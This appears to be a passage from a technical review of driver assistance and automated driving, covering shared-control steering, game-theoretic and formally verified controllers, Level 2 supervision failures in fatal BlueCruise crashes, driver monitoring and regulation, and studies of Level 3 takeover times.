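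In simulated aggressive manoeuvres, Erlien, Funke and Gerdes (2014) found that the stability and collision-avoidance envelopes sometimes conflict, as when the car can miss an obstacle only by swerving beyond the stable limit. Toyota Research Institute has responded by enlarging the stable region. Ordinary electronic stability control keeps a car within the small range of motion where it stays stable without corrective steering, but a skilled driver can recover from far outside that range. The controller in Dallas, Karino and colleagues (2024), *Safe Stability Envelopes and Shared Control for Active Vehicle Safety*, follows the driver's inputs unless they would make the car spin or leave the track. Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, approximate the recoverable states by an ellipse and define a barrier function on it.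 With this controller, an experimental car on a closed course drifted under shared control and stayed within the safe region.

Schwarting and colleagues extended minimal intervention to traffic, and to speed as well as steering. Their computer replans ten times a second and looks about nine seconds ahead:

1. It reads the driver's present steering angle and acceleration.
2. It predicts where other vehicles will be and surrounds each with an ellipse that grows with the uncertainty of the prediction.
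3. It searches for the plan closest to the driver's inputs that stays on the road and outside the ellipses. The weight on the driver's inputs falls to a tenth after half a second, and beyond that the plan mostly follows the lane.
4. It carries out the first step and starts again.

In 50 randomly generated left turns across simulated traffic, the system received inputs deliberately chosen to cause crashes, and no collision occurred. When an aggressive driver tried to accelerate into the junction, the system stopped the car, waited for a gap and then let the driver merge. It left a calm driver's inputs almost unchanged. The calculation took at most 65 milliseconds on a laptop processor. Fifty runs without a crash are still compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 6%. The simulation also gave the system the exact position of every other vehicle, which no real car has.

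The largest outdoor test is in Anderson's (2013) MIT thesis, *Constraint-Based Navigation for Safe, Shared Control of Ground Vehicles*. Twenty people drove an unmanned vehicle by remote control through an obstacle course in 1,200 trials. The controller planned a corridor instead of a path, predicted how close the driver's course would bring the vehicle to danger, and intervened more as that threat grew. Collisions fell by 78% and average speed rose by 26%. Drivers also responded 8.7% faster to a secondary task and reported a 12% greater sense of control. On average the controller took just under 43% of the available authority, which is a lot for a method meant to leave the driver alone, though the course was full of obstacles. Remote drivers also see less than a person in the vehicle, so they probably benefited more from the help.

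The remaining choice is when the controller should step in. Balachandran, Brown and colleagues (2015) explain in *Creating Predictive Haptic Feedback For Obstacle Avoidance Using a Model Predictive Control* that intervening earlier is smoother but interferes more with the driver. A system that waits until the car reaches the edge of the safe set leaves drivers free for longer but surprises them more when it intervenes.

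### Driver and controller as players in a game

Minimal intervention treats the driver's command as given, but drivers react to a controller that corrects them. Game theory models how the driver and the controller respond to each other. Each minimizes a combination of the distance from its own target and the effort it spends, and each side's best action depends on the other's.

A stripped-down lane change shows the main solutions. The driver wants to move 3.6 metres left, into the next lane, and the controller's target is the present lane. Their efforts u_H and u_A add up to the car's sideways movement y, and each side minimises its own cost:

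J_H = (y − 3.6)² + 0.25·u_H²

J_A = y² + 0.25·u_A²

Effort is costly, so even a driver without a controller would stop at 2.9 metres.

| Solution | Driver's effort | Controller's effort | Car's movement (m) | Driver's cost | Controller's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 8.0 | −6.4 | 1.6 | 20.0 | 12.8 |
| Stackelberg, driver leads | 2.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 | 11.2 | 1.2 |
| Stackelberg, controller leads | 4.5 | −2.0 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
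| Cooperative | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

In a Nash equilibrium, the driver and controller act at once, and neither can do better by changing only their own effort. They push against each other, and almost all the effort cancels out. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first, knowing how the other will respond. The leader holds back because a hard push would provoke a hard push in return. A driver who leads therefore barely moves the car, while a controller that leads lets the driver move it most of the way. In the cooperative solution, both minimise the sum of the two costs, and neither pushes against the other.

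Three of the four solutions give both sides lower cost-function values than the Nash equilibrium, but none produces a good lane change. The cooperative solution leaves the car almost exactly astride the line between the lanes, which is 1.8 metres from where the car began. Cost functions of this kind favour compromise, which makes sense when the two sides differ over the best path through a bend. But when they have chosen different lanes, one of them has to change target.

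Full models apply the same ideas over time, with equations for the vehicle's motion. Wang and colleagues' review lists applications from 2011 onwards, including collision avoidance, steering assistance and lane changes, and almost all of them use non-cooperative games. There is much less evidence that drivers behave as these games predict. *Indirect Shared Control for Cooperative Driving Between Driver and Automation in Steer-by-Wire Vehicles* comes close to addressing this. Its model assumes that drivers learn the controller's strategy and plan their own steering around it, as a Stackelberg follower would. But its simulator experiment was designed to show the advantages of the steering system rather than to test which game drivers play. Drivers may not all play the same game, since those in the Delft lane-keeping experiment responded to strong guidance in very different ways.

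### Proving when the controller should step in

*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, 2025), where HCPS stands for human-centred cyber-physical systems, uses a different sort of game to decide when a car should go from leaving the driver alone to advising, and from advising to braking. The controller wins if the car never hits the one in front, for any driver behaviour that a driver model allows.

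The driver model begins as a simulation in ACT-R, a psychological theory implemented as software, which models perception, decisions and actions in cycles of 50 milliseconds. A learning algorithm feeds the simulation sequences of following gaps, records the resulting accelerations, and condenses the behaviour into a state machine with 13 states and 52 transitions. The program UPPAAL then searches for a strategy that keeps the car safe for every behaviour the state machine allows. If none exists, the designers refine the driver model or give the automation more powers. This is how the method determines the level of automation a task needs.

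The resulting strategy has three modes. In the nominal mode, the driver's acceleration passes through unchanged. When the time gap or the time to collision falls below a warning threshold, the car gives the driver a hint to look again. Below a lower threshold, it overrides the driver and brakes.

The proof covers the 13-state machine, but real drivers are more varied. The researchers intend to run each strategy against the full simulation and feed any failures back into the learning, but they had not yet done so in the case study, which has one lane and one car ahead. In their published sample of a run, the car's acceleration also differs from the driver's in two steps labelled nominal. The columns may record slightly different moments, but this should be clear when a method is presented as correct by construction.

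### Working out what the driver intends

All of these methods need some estimate of what the driver is trying to do. Adaptive stiffness needs the driver's target angle, a game-theoretic controller needs the driver's target and cost function, and formal synthesis needs a model of the driver's responses. Minimal intervention needs the least, because it starts from the driver's current command. But the nearest safe command is the right one only if the driver's current steering already reflects where they intend to go. If there is an obstacle ahead with room on both sides and the driver steers slightly left, the nearest safe command is to pass on the left, even if the driver is about to go right.

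No sensor measures intention directly. In the spring model, the driver's torque is K_H·(θ_H − θ), so a reading of 1 newton metre could come from a stiff arm with a nearby target angle or a slack arm with a distant one. Izadi and colleagues make the same point about force sensors and propose measuring muscle stiffness as well. Other clues are the driver's gaze, which often moves before a lane change, and the car's sideways speed, which the overtaking study used. But a driver who pulls on the wheel while reaching for something on the passenger seat can produce the same sideways speed as one who means to overtake.

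The system can misread the driver in two ways. If it mistakes a deliberate lane change for a drift, the motor resists and the driver has to push harder. The error tends to correct itself if the controller gives up authority when the driver grips tightly, but the struggle escalates if the controller resists a tight grip. If the system mistakes a drift for a lane change, it gives up control when the driver most needs help. Information about hazards limits the damage, since the overtaking controller pushed the car back from an oncoming vehicle whether or not the driver had meant to pull out.

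In a game model, the controller can create a conflict where none existed by wrongly guessing what the driver wants. Suppose the controller in the lane-change example expects the driver to push left, but the driver wants to stay in the lane. The controller applies its Nash effort of −6.4 to counter a push the driver never makes. Even with the driver's best response, the car ends up 1.3 metres to the right of where both wanted it. One remedy in Wang and colleagues' review, from research on robots, is to compare the person's measured input with the input the equilibrium predicts and adjust the controller's role accordingly.

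Another remedy is to make the driver's intent easier to infer. The controller in Weiss and Gerdes's *Follow My Lead* plans several whole manoeuvres in parallel and infers which one the driver is following, so it chooses among a few candidates instead of estimating a continuous unknown. In overtaking and lane-change experiments, the driver could guide the system from one manoeuvre to the next.

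## Supervising a car that steers itself at Level 2

With haptic shared control, even a distracted driver feels some of what the motor is doing. At Level 2, the driver usually only watches, and has to notice the car's mistakes and step in without being prompted, because a system that has failed to detect a stopped car won't warn the driver about it.

Ford's BlueCruise, one of the more permissive Level 2 systems, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 129 km/h on motorways that Ford has mapped. Under the owner's manual, drivers must still watch the road at all times. Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise running, in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024, led to an unusually detailed public record of how such supervision fails.

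### Why watching is hard

In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concludes from decades of research in several industries that people are poorly suited to monitoring automation. A driver's mind may wander because nothing on the road demands a response, or the driver may choose to text or watch a video. Studies of everyday driving have found that people do more things unrelated to driving, and look away from the road for longer at a time, when using Level 2 than when driving by hand.

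A driver who has lost track of the traffic needs time to regain awareness, and an unexpected failure may not allow enough of it, according to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*. In manual driving, a driver's gaze guides the steering, and *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes how this link breaks down once the car steers itself. In an earlier obstacle-avoidance experiment cited in that paper, drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead than manual drivers, but strayed further sideways and had smaller time margins after taking over.

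Trust makes lapses in attention more likely. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 20,000 kilometres. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year could easily go a year without seeing one, and each uneventful trip would seem to justify paying a little less attention. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem as an irony of automation, in which the person who has to take over from a machine becomes less practised and less attentive as the machine improves.

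Product names can add to the misplaced trust. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) apply the term "autonowashing" (presenting driver assistance as more autonomous than it is) to names such as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". They also draw on 103 interviews with Tesla users, some of whom knowingly misused the systems, while others used them in unsafe conditions because they did not understand the systems' limits.

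Even a careful driver may have no way of learning those limits. Above about 105 km/h, BlueCruise's adaptive cruise control does not slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have not detected moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid sudden braking when the system misidentifies signs and bridges as stopped cars. The owner's manual warns that cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but doesn't mention this rule. A driver whose car has slowed smoothly behind hundreds of moving vehicles could reasonably expect it to slow for a stopped one too.

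### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, all at Volvo Cars, tested whether keeping drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel would be enough for safe supervision. They ran three test-track experiments in which a total of 106 people supervised a highly reliable automated system as it drove. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag directly ahead.

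Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the path and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers explicitly told drivers about the system's limitations and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%.

Victor and colleagues attribute these crashes to a mismatch between what the drivers expected and what the car did. The drivers saw the obstacle but did not understand that they had to act. Waiting a moment to see whether the car will brake does no harm when it does brake, and people learn to wait after the car has driven faultlessly for half an hour. The researchers conclude that engagement is partly cognitive, and that a driver can be looking at a threat without being ready to respond. They recommend either automation that does not depend on the driver or an assistance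 system that drivers clearly understand they must lead. Some forms of shared control would meet the second description.

A test track may exaggerate the effect, since people there may assume that the experimenters would not let them get hurt. But the scenario is realistic. In both BlueCruise crashes, a car ahead swerved around the stopped vehicle moments before the Ford hit it, and neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

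### How the car checks on its driver

The older method of checking on the driver uses a torque sensor to detect the small forces that hands exert on the steering wheel. Some cars instead have a rim that senses touch. In BlueCruise's hands-on mode, the first warning appears after 15 seconds without steering input. The method shows at most that someone is holding the wheel. It also annoys attentive drivers, who may hold the wheel too lightly for the sensor to detect. One Tesla owner interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to show that hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off.

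The newer method uses a camera. In the Ford Mustang Mach-E of both crashes, hands-free monitoring worked as follows:

1. A camera on the steering column follows the driver's head and eyes and assigns each look to a zone, such as the windscreen, the centre screen or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attention to the road.
2. After five seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a visual alert, usually with a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument display, the chime follows three seconds later.
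3. If the driver still does not look up, the alerts become more urgent, with continuous sound and a signal that the driver can feel.
4. As a last resort, the car brakes to 10 km/h or to a complete stop.

At 120 km/h, a car travels about 167 metres in the five seconds before the first alert. Some systems also have a lock-out, which withdraws the assistance from a driver who keeps ignoring the reminders. Another Tesla owner described forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, after which the car would "beep, and then it'll kick you out."

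The San Antonio driver received two alerts in the last 30 seconds, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the final five seconds, he looked at the car's central screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road in between for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The NTSB judged that one second in total looking at the road was too little for him to recognise the stopped Honda as a hazard. But a look of 0.2 seconds was enough to restart the five-second timer, so the monitor counted him as attentive.

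The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates new cars for safety, requires stricter monitoring for its top ratings.

| | Ford's system in the two crashes | Euro NCAP's requirement for top ratings |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the clock | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
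| Phone use | Not detected | Detected |

The San Antonio driver looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds in the last 30 seconds before the crash. Under Euro NCAP's rule for repeated glances, this should have triggered a warning before the crash, unless he had looked at the road for two seconds and reset the count. He might not have heeded the warning, since he had just had two alerts and gone back to the screen.

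In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded the driver as looking ahead for the last five seconds, although she had been drinking and was probably using her phone. Investigators reconstructed her position in a similar car and found that the system could mistake looking at an object in the driver's line of sight for watching the road. Some drivers also deliberately defeat monitoring, so the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, includes resistance to manipulation in its ratings.

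IIHS researchers followed people new to Tesla's Autopilot for several weeks and reported in 2024 that the drivers learned to respond to reminders sooner, so fewer reminders escalated. But the drivers also adapted their behaviour to make room for distracting activities. A fall in escalated warnings may therefore mean only that drivers have learned the system's timing, and carmakers cannot take it as proof of better supervision.

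### Rules on keeping the driver engaged

UN Regulation 171 sets the international rules for Level 2 systems and has been in force since September 2024. It requires the car to detect a disengaged driver, escalate its warnings, and respond safely if the driver remains unresponsive. If the driver repeatedly fails to stay engaged, the car must disable the system for the rest of the trip. The United States is not a party to the UN agreement behind the regulation and has no equivalent rule.

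The European Union separately requires cars to monitor the driver's gaze and warn of distraction, both in manual driving and with Level 2 running. The requirement has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. In the United States, the NTSB in 2020 asked SAE International and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to develop a driver-monitoring standard together. According to NHTSA, SAE International showed little interest. NHTSA continued its research alone and presented early results in November 2025.

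In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require monitoring that adds up short glances away from the road and distinguishes looking at the road from looking at something in the way. Such a rule would have addressed the monitoring failures in San Antonio and Philadelphia, but it would not have helped the drivers on Volvo's test track, who were already looking at the obstacle.

### When drivers step in

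*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examines what drivers do when they intervene, using 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 vehicle models. The recordings come from cars fitted with openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that either drives the car itself or records while the factory system drives. About two thirds of the clips show factory systems. Each clip lasts 20 seconds and is centred on the moment the assistance switched off.

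About 60% of the takeovers came before a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light or sign, which drivers could plan for. Wang and Zhou set these aside and studied 6,206 takeovers that began while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. In 65.6% of the cases where drivers braked or steered, they began before the system switched off, though typically by less than a tenth of a second. The order depends partly on how each system detects the driver's input.

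The danger often continued to grow after the driver took over. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

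A car travelling at 90 km/h, 40 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, has a time to collision of four seconds if neither changes speed. When the driver brakes, the gap keeps shrinking until the speeds match, but the time to collision starts to rise once the deceleration exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap. Here that is 10² / 40 = 2.5 metres per second squared, assuming the car ahead keeps its speed. Until braking reaches that level, the time to collision keeps falling even though the driver is already responding.

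Wang and Zhou fitted a braking model to 822 of the takeovers. It gives the driver's deceleration as

3.21 · v^0.74 · s^(−0.22) · Λ

where v is the car's speed in metres per second, s the gap in metres, and Λ the closing speed divided by the gap. Λ measures looming, or how quickly the car is using up the remaining space, and the model applies a delay of about a third of a second to the gap and closing speed. In the example, Λ is 10 / 40 = 0.25, and the predicted deceleration is about 3.9 metres per second squared, enough to reverse the trend once it has built up.

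Drivers were more likely to take over when the assisted car let a gap close faster than the model's average driver would. For every extra 0.01 per second of looming, the odds of the driver switching off the assistance in the next quarter of a second were about 20% higher. But this measure improved predictions of takeovers only slightly, because current speeds and distances already contained most of the information.

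In a separate review of 749 takeovers with small margins or violent manoeuvres, 43% involved the car closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead and 11% involved another vehicle cutting in suddenly. In about 30% of the rapid-closing cases, the vehicle visible on video was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared there late or did not match the data. Whether a sensor or the software was responsible cannot be determined from the recordings.

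People who install openpilot, or send in their recordings, are probably more interested in driving technology than most Level 2 users. The dataset starts from moments when the assistance switched off, so it cannot be used to count the times a driver should have stepped in but did not. It also does not show how often the car would have resolved the conflict by itself.

### Does Level 2 prevent crashes?

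Some of the technology that comes with Level 2 clearly helps. In research that Mukherjee and colleagues cite, automatic emergency braking with forward-collision warning cut rear-end crashes by about half and rear-end crashes with injuries by 56%. But emergency braking works even if the driver never switches on lane centring. In 2024, IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied insurance claims and crash records for BMW and Nissan cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes beyond those that emergency braking and similar features already prevent.

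American crash reports cannot be used to calculate crash rates for Level 2 systems, because NHTSA does not collect the distance that cars travel with the systems on. Since July 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was running. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while nine carmakers had reported fewer than ten each. Most of the difference probably comes from how the companies learn about crashes. Tesla's cars transmit crash data automatically, and 83% of its reports came from this source. Ford's data programmes did not transmit airbag deployments, and Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum.

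Tesla does publish comparisons. Its finance chief has called a car using Full Self-Driving "10x safer" than one with a human driver, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has displayed a chart claiming "85% less crashes". Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA in which Edward Markey and a fellow senator, Richard Blumenthal, listed objections, most of them from an investigation by Reuters:

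- Tesla counted crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, a broader category that includes many milder ones.
- It compared its cars with the average vehicle on American roads, which is much older and has fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash only if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
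- It relied on data sent by the car, which a severe crash can cut off.

All four choices tend to make the system look safer. The first is the easiest to correct, because federal figures for airbag crashes exist. The five-second limit matters because a driver may take over from a failing system and still crash more than five seconds later. About a quarter of the closing conflicts that Wang and Zhou studied were still unresolved five seconds after the switch-off. The published comparison therefore cannot establish that Tesla's system is safer than a human driver, though these problems do not show that it is more dangerous.

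Figures that suggest the opposite also have problems. The car-search company iSeeCars ranked Tesla as the brand with the highest fatal crash rate for models from 2018 to 2022, at 5.6 fatal crashes per billion vehicle miles. That rate covers driving with and without automation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of automation.

### What American investigators found

The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to a driver who relied too much on BlueCruise and was distracted, probably by the navigation system. It blamed the Philadelphia crash on the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, along with likely phone use and overreliance on the system. The Ford in Philadelphia was travelling at 116 km/h in a 72 km/h work zone. The crashes killed three people in the stopped vehicles.

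The board also criticised Ford's design. Drivers could switch off automatic emergency braking and still use BlueCruise, which also worked hands-free in work zones with reduced speed limits. Ford's speed-limiting cruise control was optional, and drivers could set it to exceed the limit by up to 32 km/h. The board asked Ford to require emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on and to reduce the 32 km/h margin. Emergency braking might not have prevented either crash. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to react to a stopped car under most of the conditions involved. A Ford spokesperson told CNN that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise."

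In 2018, a driver in Mountain View, California, died when a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered into a damaged highway barrier while he was playing a game on his phone. The NTSB later pressed carmakers that judged driver engagement by steering-wheel torque alone to find a better method. NHTSA opened a defect investigation into Autopilot in 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update with stronger controls and alerts to keep drivers attentive.

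The most active federal inquiries concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla sells for city streets as well as motorways. It relies on cameras alone, so glare, fog or dust can affect it badly. Tesla developed a function to detect when the cameras' view is degraded and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, and raises the concern that this function fails. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not recognise the poor visibility or warn the driver until immediately before impact. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla judged that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

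To supervise a system in fog, a driver needs some idea of how well it can see, and these drivers had no warning that it could not see. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, which can lead to a recall. According to Electrek, the agency has two other investigations into the same system. One concerns 58 incidents in which cars reportedly broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights, and the other concerns how Tesla reports crashes.

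Crashes that look like failures of supervision sometimes have other causes. In June, a Model 3 ran into a house in Katy, Texas, at more than 110 km/h and killed a 76-year-old woman (Condon, 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*). The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, but the NTSB concluded in a July report that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

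## How long drivers need to take over at Level 3

A Level 3 car alerts drivers when they need to take over, so they do not have to spot the problem themselves as they would at Level 2. But a driver who is reading when the alert comes has to look up, make sense of the traffic and act before the car reaches its limit. Well over a hundred experiments have measured how long this takes.

### The steps of a takeover

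A takeover usually runs as follows, though some of the steps overlap:

1. The car detects that it is approaching a limit, such as a stationary vehicle in its lane or a stretch without lane markings.
2. It issues a takeover request.
3. The driver notices the request and looks at the road.
4. The driver puts down whatever they were holding and moves their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals.
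5. The driver works out what is wrong and chooses a response, often while still moving into position.
6. The driver makes the first deliberate steering or braking input.
7. The driver completes the manoeuvre and settles into stable driving.

Takeover time runs from the request to step 6. The time budget also starts with the request, but it lasts until the car reaches its limit.

Researchers disagree about when takeover time ends. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and trace part of the confusion to an international definition under which takeover time ends at "the start of manual driving". Some researchers take this to mean when the driver puts their hands on the wheel or presses a button, and others when the driver first consciously steers or brakes. If a driver grips the wheel after 1.5 seconds and starts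 to steer after 3, studies could therefore report either figure as the takeover time.

Even researchers who measure takeover time up to the driver's first input detect that input differently. The most common rule is a 2° turn of the wheel or 10% travel of the brake pedal, whichever comes first, but some researchers instead use a minimum steering acceleration. Neither rule distinguishes a deliberate correction from a startled jerk.

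### The average and the slowest drivers

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 experiments involving 4,556 participants. The mean takeover time, averaged across 520 experimental conditions, was 2.72 seconds. It was 2.80 seconds for Level 3 and above and 2.14 seconds for Level 2.

A car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 98 metres in 2.72 seconds and 361 metres in 10 seconds, the takeover time Mercedes chose for Drive Pilot. At 64 km/h, the limit for Drive Pilot's American version, a car covers 178 metres in 10 seconds.

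Average takeover times across experimental conditions range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the highest is an outlier from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The next highest is 8.7 seconds, and about 87% are 4 seconds or less. These averages don't show how long the slowest drivers took, who are the most likely to crash.

Takeover times vary far more between drivers when nothing is urgent. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people either read a newspaper or monitor the system in a motorway simulation at 113 km/h, then prompted them to take over in ordinary traffic. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and the car would have travelled about 800 metres during the longest takeover. Readers were slower and more variable than monitors. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*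 (2017), Eriksson warns against using time budgets from emergency experiments, such as seven seconds, for routine handovers, because rushed drivers may swerve or brake harshly and endanger others.

Takeover times are right-skewed: most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a minority take much longer. In the 14 experiments that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 1.12 times the median. As a rough estimate, if individual times follow a log-normal distribution, a common right-skewed shape, a mean of 2.72 seconds implies a median of 2.4 seconds. About 40% of drivers would then need longer than the mean, 5% more than 5.3 seconds, 1% more than 7.4 seconds, and one in a thousand more than 10.7 seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels 268 metres in 7.4 seconds.

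The true tail of takeover times is probably longer. Experiments usually leave out people who never respond, which lowers the reported mean, and a log-normal curve fitted to alert volunteers is little use for predicting how long a sleeping driver would take. Zhang and colleagues caution that their averages cannot establish a safe time budget.

### What makes drivers slower or faster

Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of each factor by comparing pairs of conditions within the same experiment and by fitting a statistical model to all 520 averages. The model's baseline is a typical urgent takeover, in which a driver busy with a visual task responds to a sound in 2.15 seconds.

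| Change in the situation | Average difference within experiments (s) | Difference in the model (s) |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 | +1.28 |
| Device in the driver's hand | +1.33 | +0.56 |
| Eyes closed before the request | +1.19 | not included |
| Other road users to consider | +0.49 | +0.43 |
| Visual task, no handheld device | +0.29 | +0.20 |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 | not included |
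| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 | not included |

The figures within experiments for closed eyes, traffic and anticipation come from five or fewer experiments each.

Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time, which suggests that takeover time depends on motivation as well as ability. With time to spare, they check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before taking over. A fast takeover may therefore indicate an emergency, and carmakers gain little by aiming for the shortest possible time.

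In 92 of the 129 experiments, each participant drove in several conditions, and people were about a second faster on their second takeover than on their first. The averages may therefore be too short for everyday drivers who rarely have to take over, because they may respond more like first-time participants.

Drivers holding a phone or tablet take over more slowly, mainly because moving their arms back to the wheel takes longer than perceiving and understanding the request. Zhang and colleagues recommend prohibiting handheld tasks where an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest mounted displays as safer. Tasks that occupied only the ears or the mind had no reliable effect on the average takeover time.

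This may explain a result that otherwise seems to conflict with research on distraction. In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) found that the type of hazard influenced simulated takeovers more than secondary tasks did. Drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres for pedestrians than for crashed vehicles. But the secondary tasks were conversation and a memory exercise, which left drivers' eyes and hands free, so the experiment does not show that reading or texting is harmless.

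Drivers usually take over more slowly in traffic, because they have to look around before choosing what to do. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers without a secondary task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Other researchers have found no such delay, and drivers with a low mental load can look at the road sooner when oncoming traffic is heavy.

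Evidence on age is also mixed, and experiments that directly compared age groups show no clear effect overall. Körber's older drivers were about as fast as the younger ones, whereas Li and colleagues measured 4.33 seconds for older drivers and 3.61 for younger ones after reading. Older people process information more slowly, but they may also be more cautious and less absorbed in other tasks, which would offset their slower processing. Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving*, trained a machine-learning model on Zhang's data, in which takeover time rises with age until 45 and then falls. Few of the participants were over 45, so the evidence for the decline is weak.

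### Sleepy and sleeping drivers

Long stretches with nothing to do make drivers sleepier and less ready to respond. The experiment in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), which tests scents and sounds as reminders, therefore includes 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving. Fatigue can also affect how people drive after they respond. In another simulator experiment, which gave drivers five seconds to take over, tired drivers braked harder, chose poorer paths and had a higher crash risk than alert ones.

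Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, studied takeovers after sleep, which Level 3 does not allow. They told 24 volunteers to sleep no more than four hours the night before, then let them nap in a simulator with the seat reclined to 45°. When the takeover request came, the seat moved upright and the driver had 30 seconds to press a button on the steering wheel. Drivers took 16.4 seconds on average. In almost half of the drives, however, the driver was already awake when the request came, so the 30-second limit, the moving seat and the button also contributed to the long average.

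Takeover times rose clearly only after light sleep. People who woke from deeper sleep were not reliably slower than people who had stayed awake, but they made more driving errors afterwards. Their heart rate was also about 9.5 beats per minute higher in the first 30 seconds of manual driving, which the researchers think may reflect stress. A system that checked only how soon the driver pressed the button would have missed most of these effects.

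### A fast takeover can still be a bad one

In *Highly automated driving*, Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues (2025) tested takeovers that required a difficult decision. Participants in a simulator read a text while the car followed another vehicle at 110 km/h. The reading task stopped, and two seconds later the vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing a stationary car. The driver had eight seconds to reach a safe solution while two faster cars approached in the next lane. Three seconds after the request, the first was already in the blind spot.

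Of the 113 drivers in the analysis, 50 crashed, mostly into the first of the faster cars. Of the 63 who avoided a collision, 41 stopped or slowed until both cars had passed, and 22 merged between them. Eight seconds is roughly three times the average takeover time in Zhang's data, and most drivers could have made some input in that time. The hard part was judging whether the next lane was free. Drivers who crashed also remembered less about the surrounding vehicles and their speeds.

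The researchers tried to predict who would succeed from age, driving experience, and tests of memory, attention and coordination. Their best model was right 71% of the time, compared with 56% for predicting that everyone would succeed. Its strongest predictors were spatial memory, hand-eye coordination and annual mileage. The model was the best of 32,767 combinations of predictors compared on the same drivers, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

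In an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, a harder secondary task did not delay drivers in returning their hands to the wheel, but it made the takeover worse. Drivers may also need time to regain their feel for steering. In an unpublished brain-imaging study that Schnebelen and colleagues cite, activity in areas that handle vision and coordinate movement differed just after a takeover from activity during continuous manual driving. The researchers inferred that steering coordination was still impaired, although brain activity alone cannot show how long the car's path is affected.

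Researchers have not agreed on how to measure takeover quality. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators in their review, ranging from sideways acceleration to heart rate, and some can conflict. For example, a driver who brakes hard may keep a long minimum time to collision, which suggests a safe takeover, but frighten the passengers and force the car behind to brake.

### Simulators and real roads

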